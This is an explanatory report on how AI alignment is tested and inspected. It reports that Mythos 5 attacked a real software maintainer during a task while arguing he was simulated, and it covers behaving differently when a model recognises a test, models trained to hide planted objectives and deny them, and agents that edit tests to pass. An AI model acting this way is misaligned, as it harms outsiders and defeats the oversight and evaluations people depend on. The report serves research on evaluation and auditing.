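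If the model had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, evidence that he was real should have reduced the attacks. That evidence changed the model's answers about whether he was real but did not reduce its attacks. The explicit prohibition stopped most of them. This is good evidence against the innocent explanation, but the answers and the actions came from separate continuations of the same summary, and a model in the middle of a task might not be acting on the belief it reports when asked.

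The researchers therefore also questioned the model after each turn of the 25 replays with all 16 additions. It answered "simulated" more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support that change. The belief may have helped keep the attack going, but it seems to have grown along with the attack rather than started it.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of *motivated reasoning*, in which a conclusion depends on whether it would allow the task to continue. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files too. In 34 per cent it argued that the exercise must be solvable, assuming that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12 per cent it treated dates in 2026 as a sign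 that the environment was artificial, although the year was 2026.

All of these arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, but this is limited evidence because he was real, and any model that concluded otherwise had to rely on bad arguments. Mythos 5 used more of these bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which is stronger evidence because it makes a simple lack of ability an unlikely explanation.

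The researchers suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task, though they had no access to the details of training and regard their evidence as indirect. In the behavioural selection model, this would be a habit that earned reward. A reward-seeking model might behave in the same way if it believed that graders reward finished tasks, and the replays do not distinguish these two explanations. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also showed a gap between answers and actions. They often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

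### Why did newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a broader test, using 100 invented cybersecurity exercises in simulated environments. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver an attack on an outsider and, when it stopped before trying, the main reason for stopping that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping |
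|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but their stated reasons predict different behaviour if an attack becomes easier. A natural test would be to remove the obstacles and see whether the models behave differently. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because about three quarters of its runs ended early when it reached its limit on how much text it could process.

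The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better. They may have better motives, but their reasoning also showed much more *evaluation awareness*, meaning recognition that they were probably being tested, particularly for alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility unprompted in only 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45 per cent of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

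Anthropic and UK AISI agree on much of the diagnosis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already blamed motivated reasoning, a willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task, and failures of operational security. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree over whether the newer models behave better because of improved training or because of evaluation awareness. UK AISI leaves the question open because of evaluation awareness, so Anthropic presumably gives training more of the credit.

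An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. If a newer model still refused to attack when it believed the exercise was ordinary work, better training would be the more likely explanation. Such an experiment needs care, because the behaviour of Mythos 5 suggests that changing what a model says about its situation may not change what it acts on.

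### How often do models suspect a test?

A model that recognises a test of its alignment may behave better than it would in real use, while one that believes the people and computers around it are simulated may behave worse, because no real harm seems possible. In UK AISI's broader test, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for each of the other models. The researchers therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays. Its 32 per cent in the table still records actions outside the exercise's rules, but it is a poor guide to what the model would do on the real internet.

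Companies publish some figures of their own in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. They measure different things, so they don't form a single trend:

- OpenAI's system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Sol gives a rate of simulation awareness of 0.76 per cent in the company's internal use, as Järviniemi and colleagues note. This was real work, so the suspicion was wrong.
- The card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. As Højmark and colleagues report, it detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes.
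- The card for Claude Fable 5, which they also cite, found that the model increasingly kept track of whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour.

A model's false statements that it is in a simulation may matter even if they occur in fewer than 1 per cent of real tasks. Suppose a model says it is in a simulation in 24 per cent of tests and 0.76 per cent of real tasks, and performs 100 real tasks for every test. For every 100 tests, it would make 24 true statements in testing and 76 false ones in real work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

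### A theorem about tests that a model can recognise

The theorem by Santos-Grueiro states formally what evaluation awareness does to behavioural tests. It makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees what the system does in a finite set of situations.
2. Systems can act on cues that go with being tested, such as the wording of their instructions.
3. At least two possible systems behave identically in every tested situation, whatever cues the test provides, but differently in some other situation.

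Therefore, no test of this kind, based on behaviour alone, can distinguish those two systems. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, because the general proof about colour and shape applies to any two systems that behave identically throughout the test, whether or not either can recognise a test. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes the assumption plausible even for very thorough tests. Even if an evaluator included every kind of task that occurs in real use, a system could still behave differently in real use if some cue allowed it to recognise the test.

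Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In testing, guardrails always mark the safe route. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another does so only when there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky short cut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. When guardrails were present only half the time, the rates rose to 0.024 per cent for the first and 48.4 per cent for the second.

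The theorem covers ordinary reliance on a proxy as well as deliberate pretence. Tests are still useful under the theorem, because they find failures and measure behaviour under the conditions they cover. The theorem doesn't imply that well-behaved models are hiding anything, and it gives no probability that training will produce a system that behaves well only in tests. If we knew the range of possible systems was narrow enough, the third assumption would be false and a test might identify the system.

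Santos-Grueiro argues that a natural preference for simple rules won't prevent a model from learning to behave differently when it is being evaluated. To support this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model to choose between two harmless responses according to whether its instructions included notice of an evaluation. This shows that a model can easily learn such a rule when it is trained on examples that require it. Ordinary training doesn't contain those examples, so the experiment doesn't show how often the rule would develop without them.

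The paper also gives a more constructive result, a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and real use. Let V be the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between the two settings, and let I be the information that the model's observations carry about which setting it is in, measured in natural units, with both settings equally likely beforehand. Then

V ≤ √(2I).

If the only difference between tests and real tasks is a phrase that appears in 55 per cent of tests and 45 per cent of real tasks, then I is about 0.005 and V is at most about 0.10. A behaviour that never occurs in testing can therefore occur in at most about 10 per cent of real tasks. If the phrase appeared in every test and in no real task, I would be about 0.69 and the formula would give a limit above 1, which would not restrict how often the behaviour could occur in real tasks.

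Evaluators can learn more by making tests harder to recognise, even if they cannot remove every cue. The task itself can be a cue, because an artificial exercise that never comes up in real work reveals that the model is being tested, even if its wording never mentions a test.

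## Can inspecting the network's internals replace tests on new inputs?

An evaluator who could read a model's target directly from its internals would not have to worry whether the model recognises a test. The weights must contain this information in some form, because they determine the network's output for every possible input, including the red squares absent from training.

For a small enough network, inspection is sufficient. Suppose the network calculates a × colour + b × shape, as in an earlier example. Its scores for the training pictures reveal only a + b, but anyone who opens the file and reads a = 13 and b = −3 can calculate the score for any figure.

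A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can read a rule off them in this way. We can use them to calculate the network's answer to a particular red square, but that is the same as running the network on it, so someone still has to think of trying one. Inspection would add most if it gave a general description of what the network does, because that would also cover inputs nobody has thought of. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for such descriptions. Their methods mostly work from examples, and if the examples all come from training, it is again unclear whether the network is tracking colour or shape.

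### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity and predicts some property of the input. Suppose one unit in the network has an activity of 2 for red figures and 0 for blue ones, while another has an activity of 1 for circles and 0 for squares. The designers want to find where the network represents shape. They train a probe that calculates

p × (activity of the colour unit) + q × (activity of the shape unit),

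and they want it to output 1 for circles and 0 for squares. If they have only red circles and blue squares, any weights with 2p + q = 1 are perfect:

| p | q | Red circle | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training that starts with both weights at zero produces the last row, because it changes each weight in proportion to the activity of its unit. The resulting probe depends mostly on colour, only because the colour unit happens to have larger values. It outputs 0.8 for a red square, although the designers would call it a shape probe.

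Adding red squares and blue circles to the probe's training set would leave only p = 0 and q = 1. But anyone who has those pictures can test the network on them directly. Even the corrected probe would establish only that the network contains information about shape, which it might not use in its answers. In the late 2010s, researchers used probes to compile a large catalogue of information that networks contain. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers still need to consider carefully what the presence of information shows.

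Lie detection has the same difficulty. One way to train a lie-detecting probe is to instruct a model to lie in some conversations and be honest in others, then compare its activity. The probe might learn to detect either lying or the effects of the instruction. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on models instructed to lie, and then on 13 models they had trained to conceal something. One of the 13 wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

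The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on models that had learned to lie in training. The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

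That choice was hard to avoid, because researchers need to know what a model believes to check a lie detector, and finding that out is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs. They add that a detector of something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, could still be useful in an audit.

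### Activation patching

A probe only reads activity, whereas activation patching changes it and can therefore show what the answer depends on. Suppose a network has two units, A and B, which both have an activity of 1 for a red circle and 0 for a blue square. To find out which one matters:

1. Run the network on a red circle and save the activity of A.
2. Run the network on a blue square, but replace the activity of A with the saved value.
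3. Let the rest of the calculation continue and record the answer.
4. Do the same for B.

If replacing A changes the answer from 0 to 1 and replacing B does not, the answer to the blue square depends on A.

Patching is a counterfactual test because it puts the network into a state, with A on and B off, that no training picture produces. If A carries colour, B carries shape, and nothing else affects the answer, a red square would produce the same state and therefore the same answer, so patching would test the network on a conflict input without our having to draw one.

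However, the experiment doesn't show which cue A responds to, because A and B responded identically to every training picture. To find out, we could trace A's connections back to the pixels, which is easy in a tiny network and very hard in a large one. Otherwise we would still have to show the network a red square.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also use patching to test a complete explanation of a network. This approach, *causal abstraction*, compares the network with a simple algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define the standard measure, which works as follows:

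1. Write an algorithm with named variables, such as "let S be 1 for a circle and 0 for a square, then answer S".
2. Choose the part of the network that is supposed to hold S.
3. Pick two inputs, a *base* and a *source*.
4. Run the algorithm on the base, but give S the value that it has for the source.
5. Run the network on the base, but give the chosen part the activity that it has for the source.
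6. Compare the two answers, and repeat for every pair of inputs.

The score is the share of pairs for which the answers match. With N inputs there are N² pairs, so our two training pictures give four.

A perfect score can be misleading if patching creates a state that the network never reaches by itself. Consider a network with three units. The colour unit is 1 for red figures and 0 for blue ones. The shape unit is 1 for circles and 0 for squares, but has no connection to the output. A silent unit is 0 for every picture, although it has a strong connection to the output. The network answers 1 if

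colour + 2 × silent

is above 0.5, so it follows colour for every picture.

Suppose a researcher tests the shape algorithm and takes S to be the *sum* of the shape unit and the silent unit. That sum is 1 for a red circle and 0 for a blue square, as the algorithm requires. The smallest change that raises the sum from 0 to 1 in a blue square is to add 0.5 to each unit. The score becomes 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the answer changes to 1. To lower the sum to 0 in a red circle, we subtract 0.5 from each unit, and the score becomes 1 − 1 = 0. The other two pairs use the same picture as base and source, so nothing changes. The shape algorithm therefore matches the network on all four pairs, even though the network ignores shape.

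The silent unit caused the error, because no picture would have activated it. Comparing each patched activity with its normal range would have exposed the problem. But we can't reject every unfamiliar state. The state with A on and B off was also unfamiliar, and it was informative because a red square would produce it. To tell useful unfamiliar states from misleading ones, we need to know which states new inputs would produce.

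This problem has led to a dispute about real networks. As Méloux and colleagues recount, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching can activate "dormant pathways" and so misrepresent how a network works. Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found by their method still help to predict and control the network. That is a good reply if the aim is control, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know what the network would do with a red square. In our example, the researcher could control the answer through the sum and would still have predicted the wrong answer.

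### How many explanations fit the same network?

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation of a network. They used networks small enough to try nearly every possible explanation. Their main example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. It had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. In terms of our cues, the rule would be "red or a circle, but not both".

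They used two strategies. One looks for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right answers after everything else has gone, and then interprets each unit in the circuit as a logical operation such as AND or OR. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network where it gets a perfect score for causal abstraction. Uniqueness failed at four levels:

| Question | Perfect answers found |
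|---|---|
| Which part of the network does the work? | 85 circuits |
| What does a given circuit calculate? | 535.8 interpretations on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the two algorithms tested |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 places, counting both algorithms |

The circuit strategy therefore gave about 45,500 explanations of a network with only nine units, including its inputs and output.

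The researchers repeated the experiment with many networks. Among networks for which they found an explanation, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm strategy as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one place for one algorithm.

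Some changes to training narrowed the choice of explanations a little. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, but this effect levelled off after four operations. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400. Considering only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation. A larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

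These results matter less if the goal is only to predict the network's answers. XOR has four possible inputs, apart from noise, and the researchers checked all of them. The explanations therefore predict the same answer for every input and differ only in the process they attribute to the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

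Non-uniqueness matters more when researchers can check a circuit only on training inputs. The earlier network answers 1 if 0.6 × colour + 0.6 × shape is above 0.5. If we delete its connection from either shape or colour, the remaining circuit still classifies the training inputs, red circles and blue squares, perfectly. But the colour-only and shape-only circuits give opposite answers for a red square, and also for a blue circle. The full network answers 1 to both, so each circuit is wrong about one of them.

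Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Both circuits would fail this test if it compared scores, because leaving out either cue halves the score of a red circle.

Large models trained on varied data may have fewer competing explanations, and the results for networks trained on several tasks give this some support. But when the task stayed the same, larger networks had many more explanations. Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

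### Eliciting latent knowledge

We might train the network to output what it has learned, instead of interpreting its internals ourselves. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues described a basic obstacle to this, in a problem they called *eliciting latent knowledge*.

Suppose the network from the earlier example, which has a camera pointed at a table, also has a depth sensor whose readings people can't interpret. The sensor lets it tell a real circle from a photograph in front of the lens. We add a *reporter*, a component that reads the network's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is there a red circle on the table?" A truthful reporter answers according to the network's information about the table, while a human-imitating reporter gives the answer that a person watching the camera would believe.

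We can train the reporter only on questions that people can answer. When people are right, the truthful reporter and the human-imitating one give the same answer, so we can't distinguish them from those answers. They disagree when a photograph fools people, but people would then label the picture "yes", so any such picture in the training data would count against the truthful reporter. If two of 1,000 training pictures fooled people, the truthful reporter would score 99.8 per cent and the human-imitating one 100 per cent.

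Designers could stage some photographs themselves and label them correctly. This would rule out a reporter that imitates someone who sees only the camera's picture, but not one that imitates a person who also knows about the staging. With better checking, a truthful reporter and an imitator would disagree only on harder questions, but the reporter would be most useful on questions that nobody can check.

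The reporter that training would produce depends on inductive bias. The truthful reporter has an advantage because the network has already computed the answer. But the network may store that answer in a form that is hard to put into words, while a language model has been trained extensively to predict what people would say.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers can test their tools on models in which they have planted an objective. In 2025 Anthropic held an *auditing game* with a language model that had learned to exploit invented flaws in the system that scored its answers. One supposed flaw was a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. Further training taught the model to deny what it was doing. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing its objective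 discovered it.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, looked for latent knowledge in an open copy of this model. They added weights that switch on only after the model has answered, and trained them to make the model review its own answer honestly. None of the examples used to train these weights contained the invented flaws. The best version of the reviewer flagged 96.6 per cent of the answers that exploited a flaw and passed 95.3 per cent of those that didn't. An ordinary version of the same model, which could read the answers but had never learned about the flaws, flagged 46.1 per cent and passed 98.3 per cent.

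The ordinary model gives a rough idea of what an outsider would believe, so the large difference is good evidence that the reviewer drew on knowledge inside the audited model. Some of the reviewer's reports described the invented flaws. But the researchers chose training examples in which they could reliably judge whether the model had misbehaved, so the experiment doesn't show that the reviewer would be truthful about matters that nobody can check.

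AuditBench compares auditing tools on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. All then had one of two kinds of training to stop them from disclosing it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

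| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs internal access? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply from chosen opening words, with varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three best methods, another language model generated the varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, these methods were no better than ordinary chat. They don't need access to the network's internals, but they put the model in unusual situations, so they are close to testing it on off-distribution inputs.

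Tools with internal access raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference for models that had learned from conversations. When the training against confession was stronger, investigators with these tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than those with chat alone.

Inspection can help an investigator choose useful new inputs. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks internal activity down into simpler features that people can label. The investigator discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. Features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code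 that fitted only the test cases. Its features suggested programming contests, and the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence. Newer tools may also do better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. On a different auditing benchmark, investigators using this tool outperformed those using the alternatives. The tool also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

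Training rewards such a tool for reconstructing the network's activity accurately, whether or not its descriptions are true. In the two-cue network, the descriptions "red" and "circle" would allow equally good reconstruction for every training picture. Language models are trained on such varied text that few properties always occur together, which should reduce this problem. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sensibly checked their findings with independent methods.

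Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones a model learns by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a naturally learned target might be spread more widely. The planted behaviours also appeared in ordinary use or in response to suitable questions, while a preference for colour over shape may have no visible effect until colour and shape conflict. On the other hand, the models with planted objectives were deliberately trained not to confess them, which is rare and makes those objectives harder to find.

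Some of these models may also lack the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding. A model that has learned to deny a behaviour may know that it has the behaviour and be lying, or it may deny it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that they held the hidden beliefs. When a tool finds no hidden belief in one of them, the reason may be that the model has none.

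### The field at the end of 2026

Some researchers have become more optimistic about understanding networks in full. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual units directly, even in very large models. He blames much of the earlier difficulty on weak tools and flaws in the design of older networks. If he is right, finding the part of a network that matters will become much easier, but researchers will still need varied inputs to tell whether a unit responds to red or to circles.

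Two leading teams have moved away from full understanding as their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Nanda expects interpretability to be useful for demonstrating that a model is misaligned, but Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes him as saying that "failure to do so tells us little". The results above support this view. A suspicious feature can lead an investigator to a question that exposes a hidden behaviour, but an investigator who finds nothing may have used the wrong tool or misread its output.

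Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them down into understandable parts. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning may become less useful for catching bad behaviour. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read internal activity directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day before the update, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

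## What may be claimed, and what can be done, when the target is not identified?

Suppose neither tests nor inspection has shown whether the two-cue network follows colour or shape. By the standard Skalse and colleagues use, the difference is harmless if the network will only ever receive red circles and blue squares.

The same reasoning covers uses that differ somewhat from training. Let e be the disagreement rate between the rule the network follows and the intended one, and suppose that no event is more than B times as probable in use as in training. Receiving a conflict input is one such event. Its probability is e in training, so in use it is at most

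B × e.

If e = 0.0001 and B = 50, the two rules disagree on at most 0.5 per cent of inputs, or an average of at most 5,000 in a million decisions.

Engineers can use this limit without identifying the rival rule. If the labels are correct, the network's error rate on training-like inputs is e, the rate at which its behaviour departs from the intended target. By the earlier sample-size calculation, no errors on 30,000 new inputs of this kind would be good evidence that e is at most 0.0001. If B is 50, the network will then be wrong at most 0.5 per cent of the time in use, whatever it tracks. This is the best argument for not worrying about the target, and for many systems it is a good one. But the limit applies only to how often errors occur, and 5,000 errors matter much less in sorting holiday photographs than in braking cars.

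The argument fails for inputs outside the support. Red squares have zero probability in training, so if even one use in a million involves a red square, no value of B is large enough and the formula gives no limit. Engineers might still learn that red squares are rare by counting them in use, but a perfect record in training would not help them do so. They also cannot work out B from training data alone, because B depends on what the system will receive later.

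### Agents partly choose their own inputs

Suppose an agent considers a million plans and carries out the one that scores highest on a proxy. Of these plans, 100 score very high on the proxy but are bad by the intended standard. A plan picked at random has a 0.0001 chance of being one of the 100, so e is 0.0001. If the highest-scoring plan is one of the 100, the agent is certain to pick a bad plan, so B is 10,000 and B × e is 1.

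This is a realistic worry because an agent that only has to satisfy the proxy can ignore everything else. An agent that aims to make tests pass could repair the code or edit the tests, and editing the tests may be easier. It may also be able to edit tests in use even if it never could during training.

Small changes between training and use can also multiply over a long task. Suppose each step in use is at most 1.1 times as probable as in training, given the steps before it. A particular sequence of 50 steps can then be up to 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as probable as in training, and a sequence of 100 steps about 13,800 times. If one training sequence in 10,000 contains a conflict, then at most 1.2 per cent of 50-step sequences in use contain one. For 100-step sequences the calculated limit is above 100 per cent, so it rules nothing out. The agent that kept collecting shields had a related problem,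 because running for 200 steps instead of 25 took it into long stretches without monsters.

A classifier can also change the inputs it receives. If owners earn money when the network answers 1 for their figures, people who own squares have a reason to paint them red. Red squares then become common because the network follows colour.

### Putting conflict inputs into training

The most direct remedy is to add correctly labelled red squares and blue circles to the training set. To do this, the designers must know which features to put in conflict, be able to produce examples where they conflict, and know the correct labels.

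They also need enough examples, because training can stop at a rule that fails only on rare inputs. The share needed in practice varies. In the coin experiment, 2 per cent was enough to make a large difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner, and the mouse kept heading for that corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the mazes. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1 per cent was enough. In the photographs with overlaid textures, texture still influenced the classifier even when a quarter of the training pictures had a texture that did not match the object.

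Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a way to find useful conflicts automatically. An agent's *regret* in an environment is the best achievable score minus the agent's own. If reaching the cheese is worth 1, a mouse that runs to an empty corner has a regret of 1, and one that finds the cheese there has a regret of 0. A second program, the adversary, searches for environments where the agent's regret is high, and the agent is then trained more in those environments. As long as the mouse runs to the corner wherever the cheese is, its regret is higher when the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary searches for environments with the cheese outside the corner.

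Looking for environments with a low *score* would work less well than looking for those with high regret. An adversary could choose mazes in which walls surround the cheese, where every mouse scores 0 and has nothing to learn. Regret in those mazes is also 0, because no mouse could do better.

In the ideal case, this method gives a guarantee that does not depend on B. If the agent can see which environment it is in, some policy does as well as possible in every environment, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within 0.05 of that, the agent's regret is at most 0.05 in every environment the adversary can choose, and in any mixture of them, however rare conflicts were at the start.

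Real adversaries have to find the conflicts first. In the experiments, some adversaries replayed environments from ordinary training, while others also edited them to make new ones. When 1 per cent of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner, all the regret-based methods taught the mouse to go to the cheese, but ordinary training did not. The most successful version edited its environments and used the best achievable score in each. It worked in all three games tested, even when only one environment in 100,000 contained a conflict. When none did, the method could succeed only if its edits could create one.

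Designers usually don't know the best achievable score. The more practical versions estimated it from the best score the agent had reached in that environment, which can be far too low. In the third game, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Chests were plentiful in most training environments but scarce in the conflict environments, so the mouse rarely reached a high score there by chance. The program therefore underestimated the mouse's regret in those environments, and ordinary training did better than one of the regret-based methods.

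The approach also needs a correct reward in the unusual environments, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. If an automatic labeller had learned from red circles and blue squares, it might give red squares the label 1. More training on red squares would then strengthen the colour rule.

### Models that disagree, and people who decide

Designers who cannot think of the conflict can train several models that fit the data in different ways, then look for inputs on which the models disagree. The researchers whose bird and traffic-sign networks used different visual clues did this. For the two-cue task, a successful run would produce one network that follows colour and another that follows shape. On unlabelled pictures, the two would disagree about the red squares and blue circles, so the designers could pick those out without having thought of colour beforehand.

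The method has to distinguish meaningful differences from trivial ones. Teney and colleagues learn which changes occur naturally from a large set of unlabelled pictures, ideally ones like those the system will receive in use. The number of models also matters. Other researchers' methods train only two models to disagree as much as possible. But one of the datasets that Teney and colleagues used has four cues, each sufficient by itself, so two models that each use one cue would miss the other two.

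Teney and colleagues say that designers who have found several models must use extra information to tell which is right, such as labelled examples from new conditions or an expert's knowledge of the task. Designers can then keep a single model or combine the useful features of several.

Another option is to keep all the models and let the system answer only when they agree, leaving the other cases to a person. If one of the models follows the intended rule, every unanimous answer is correct, even if nobody knows which model that is. If the models disagree on 5,000 of a million inputs and the person spends 30 seconds on each disagreement, the review takes about 42 hours. It would take much longer if the models also disagreed for unimportant reasons. Two of the image classifiers that differed only in random seed disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary pictures, and at that rate the review would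 take more than 1,300 hours.

Checking only the inputs on which models disagree will miss any mistake that all the models share. Suppose the designers want a network to answer 1 only to large circles, but every circle in training is large. A network that tracks red and a network that tracks circles would both wrongly answer 1 to a small red circle, and nobody would check the answer because the networks agree.

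An agent can also ask for help when its situation seems unfamiliar. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work on agents that decide when to consult an expert, with a penalty for each request. This avoids training several models, but a red square might seem familiar because the network has often received both red figures and squares. The expert must also know the answer, and a photograph in front of the camera could fool someone who sees only the camera's picture.

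### Many requirements instead of one objective

A more ambitious proposal, in *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026), is to describe the intended behaviour by a large collection of separate requirements. The paper calls these proxies, but this report calls them requirements to avoid confusion with proxies such as colour. Each requirement consists of a way to measure loss (how badly the system does), a distribution of examples and the highest acceptable average loss. The designers define a probability distribution over the requirements, train the system on a random sample of them, and test it on others it has not encountered.

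Their main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate people. If it gets slightly better at predicting how people drift within a wide lane, its average score may improve even while it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. With separate requirements, good lane-keeping cannot make up for hitting things. The designers can also give hazards a large share of the requirements, however rare they are on the road. In our example, "get at least 99 per cent of red squares right" could be one requirement in twenty even if almost nobody will show the system a red square.

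Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing is enough under this scheme. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and we want to detect any system that exceeds the acceptable loss by more than 0.1 on more than 1 per cent of the requirements. We want such a system to pass by luck at most 5 per cent of the time. The numbers of examples and requirements are

examples per requirement = ln 2 / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 35

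requirements = 2 × ln(1/0.05) / 0.01 ≈ 600.

The system passes only if its average loss is acceptable on all 600 requirements. The test uses 35 examples per requirement, or 21,000 in total, and 35 examples reveal a violation of this size at least half the time. If more than 1 per cent of the requirements have such a violation, each random requirement has a more than 0.5 per cent chance of exposing one, and the chance that all 600 expose none is below 5 per cent.

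A pass is strong evidence if the designers fixed the system before sampling the requirements. If they adjust the system after a failure, they need a new sample of requirements for the next test. A good system may fail, because a system whose true loss is exactly at the limit will often exceed the limit in a sample of 35.

Designers need more tests to estimate how much worse the system does on the whole collection than on its training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method in which halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the work, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

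They also describe a way to train a system to satisfy many requirements at once:

1. Give all the training requirements equal weight and train a model on the weighted mixture.
2. Test the model on fresh examples from each requirement.
3. Give more weight to the requirements on which it did badly, and train another model.
4. Repeat this many times. In use, pick one of the models at random each time.

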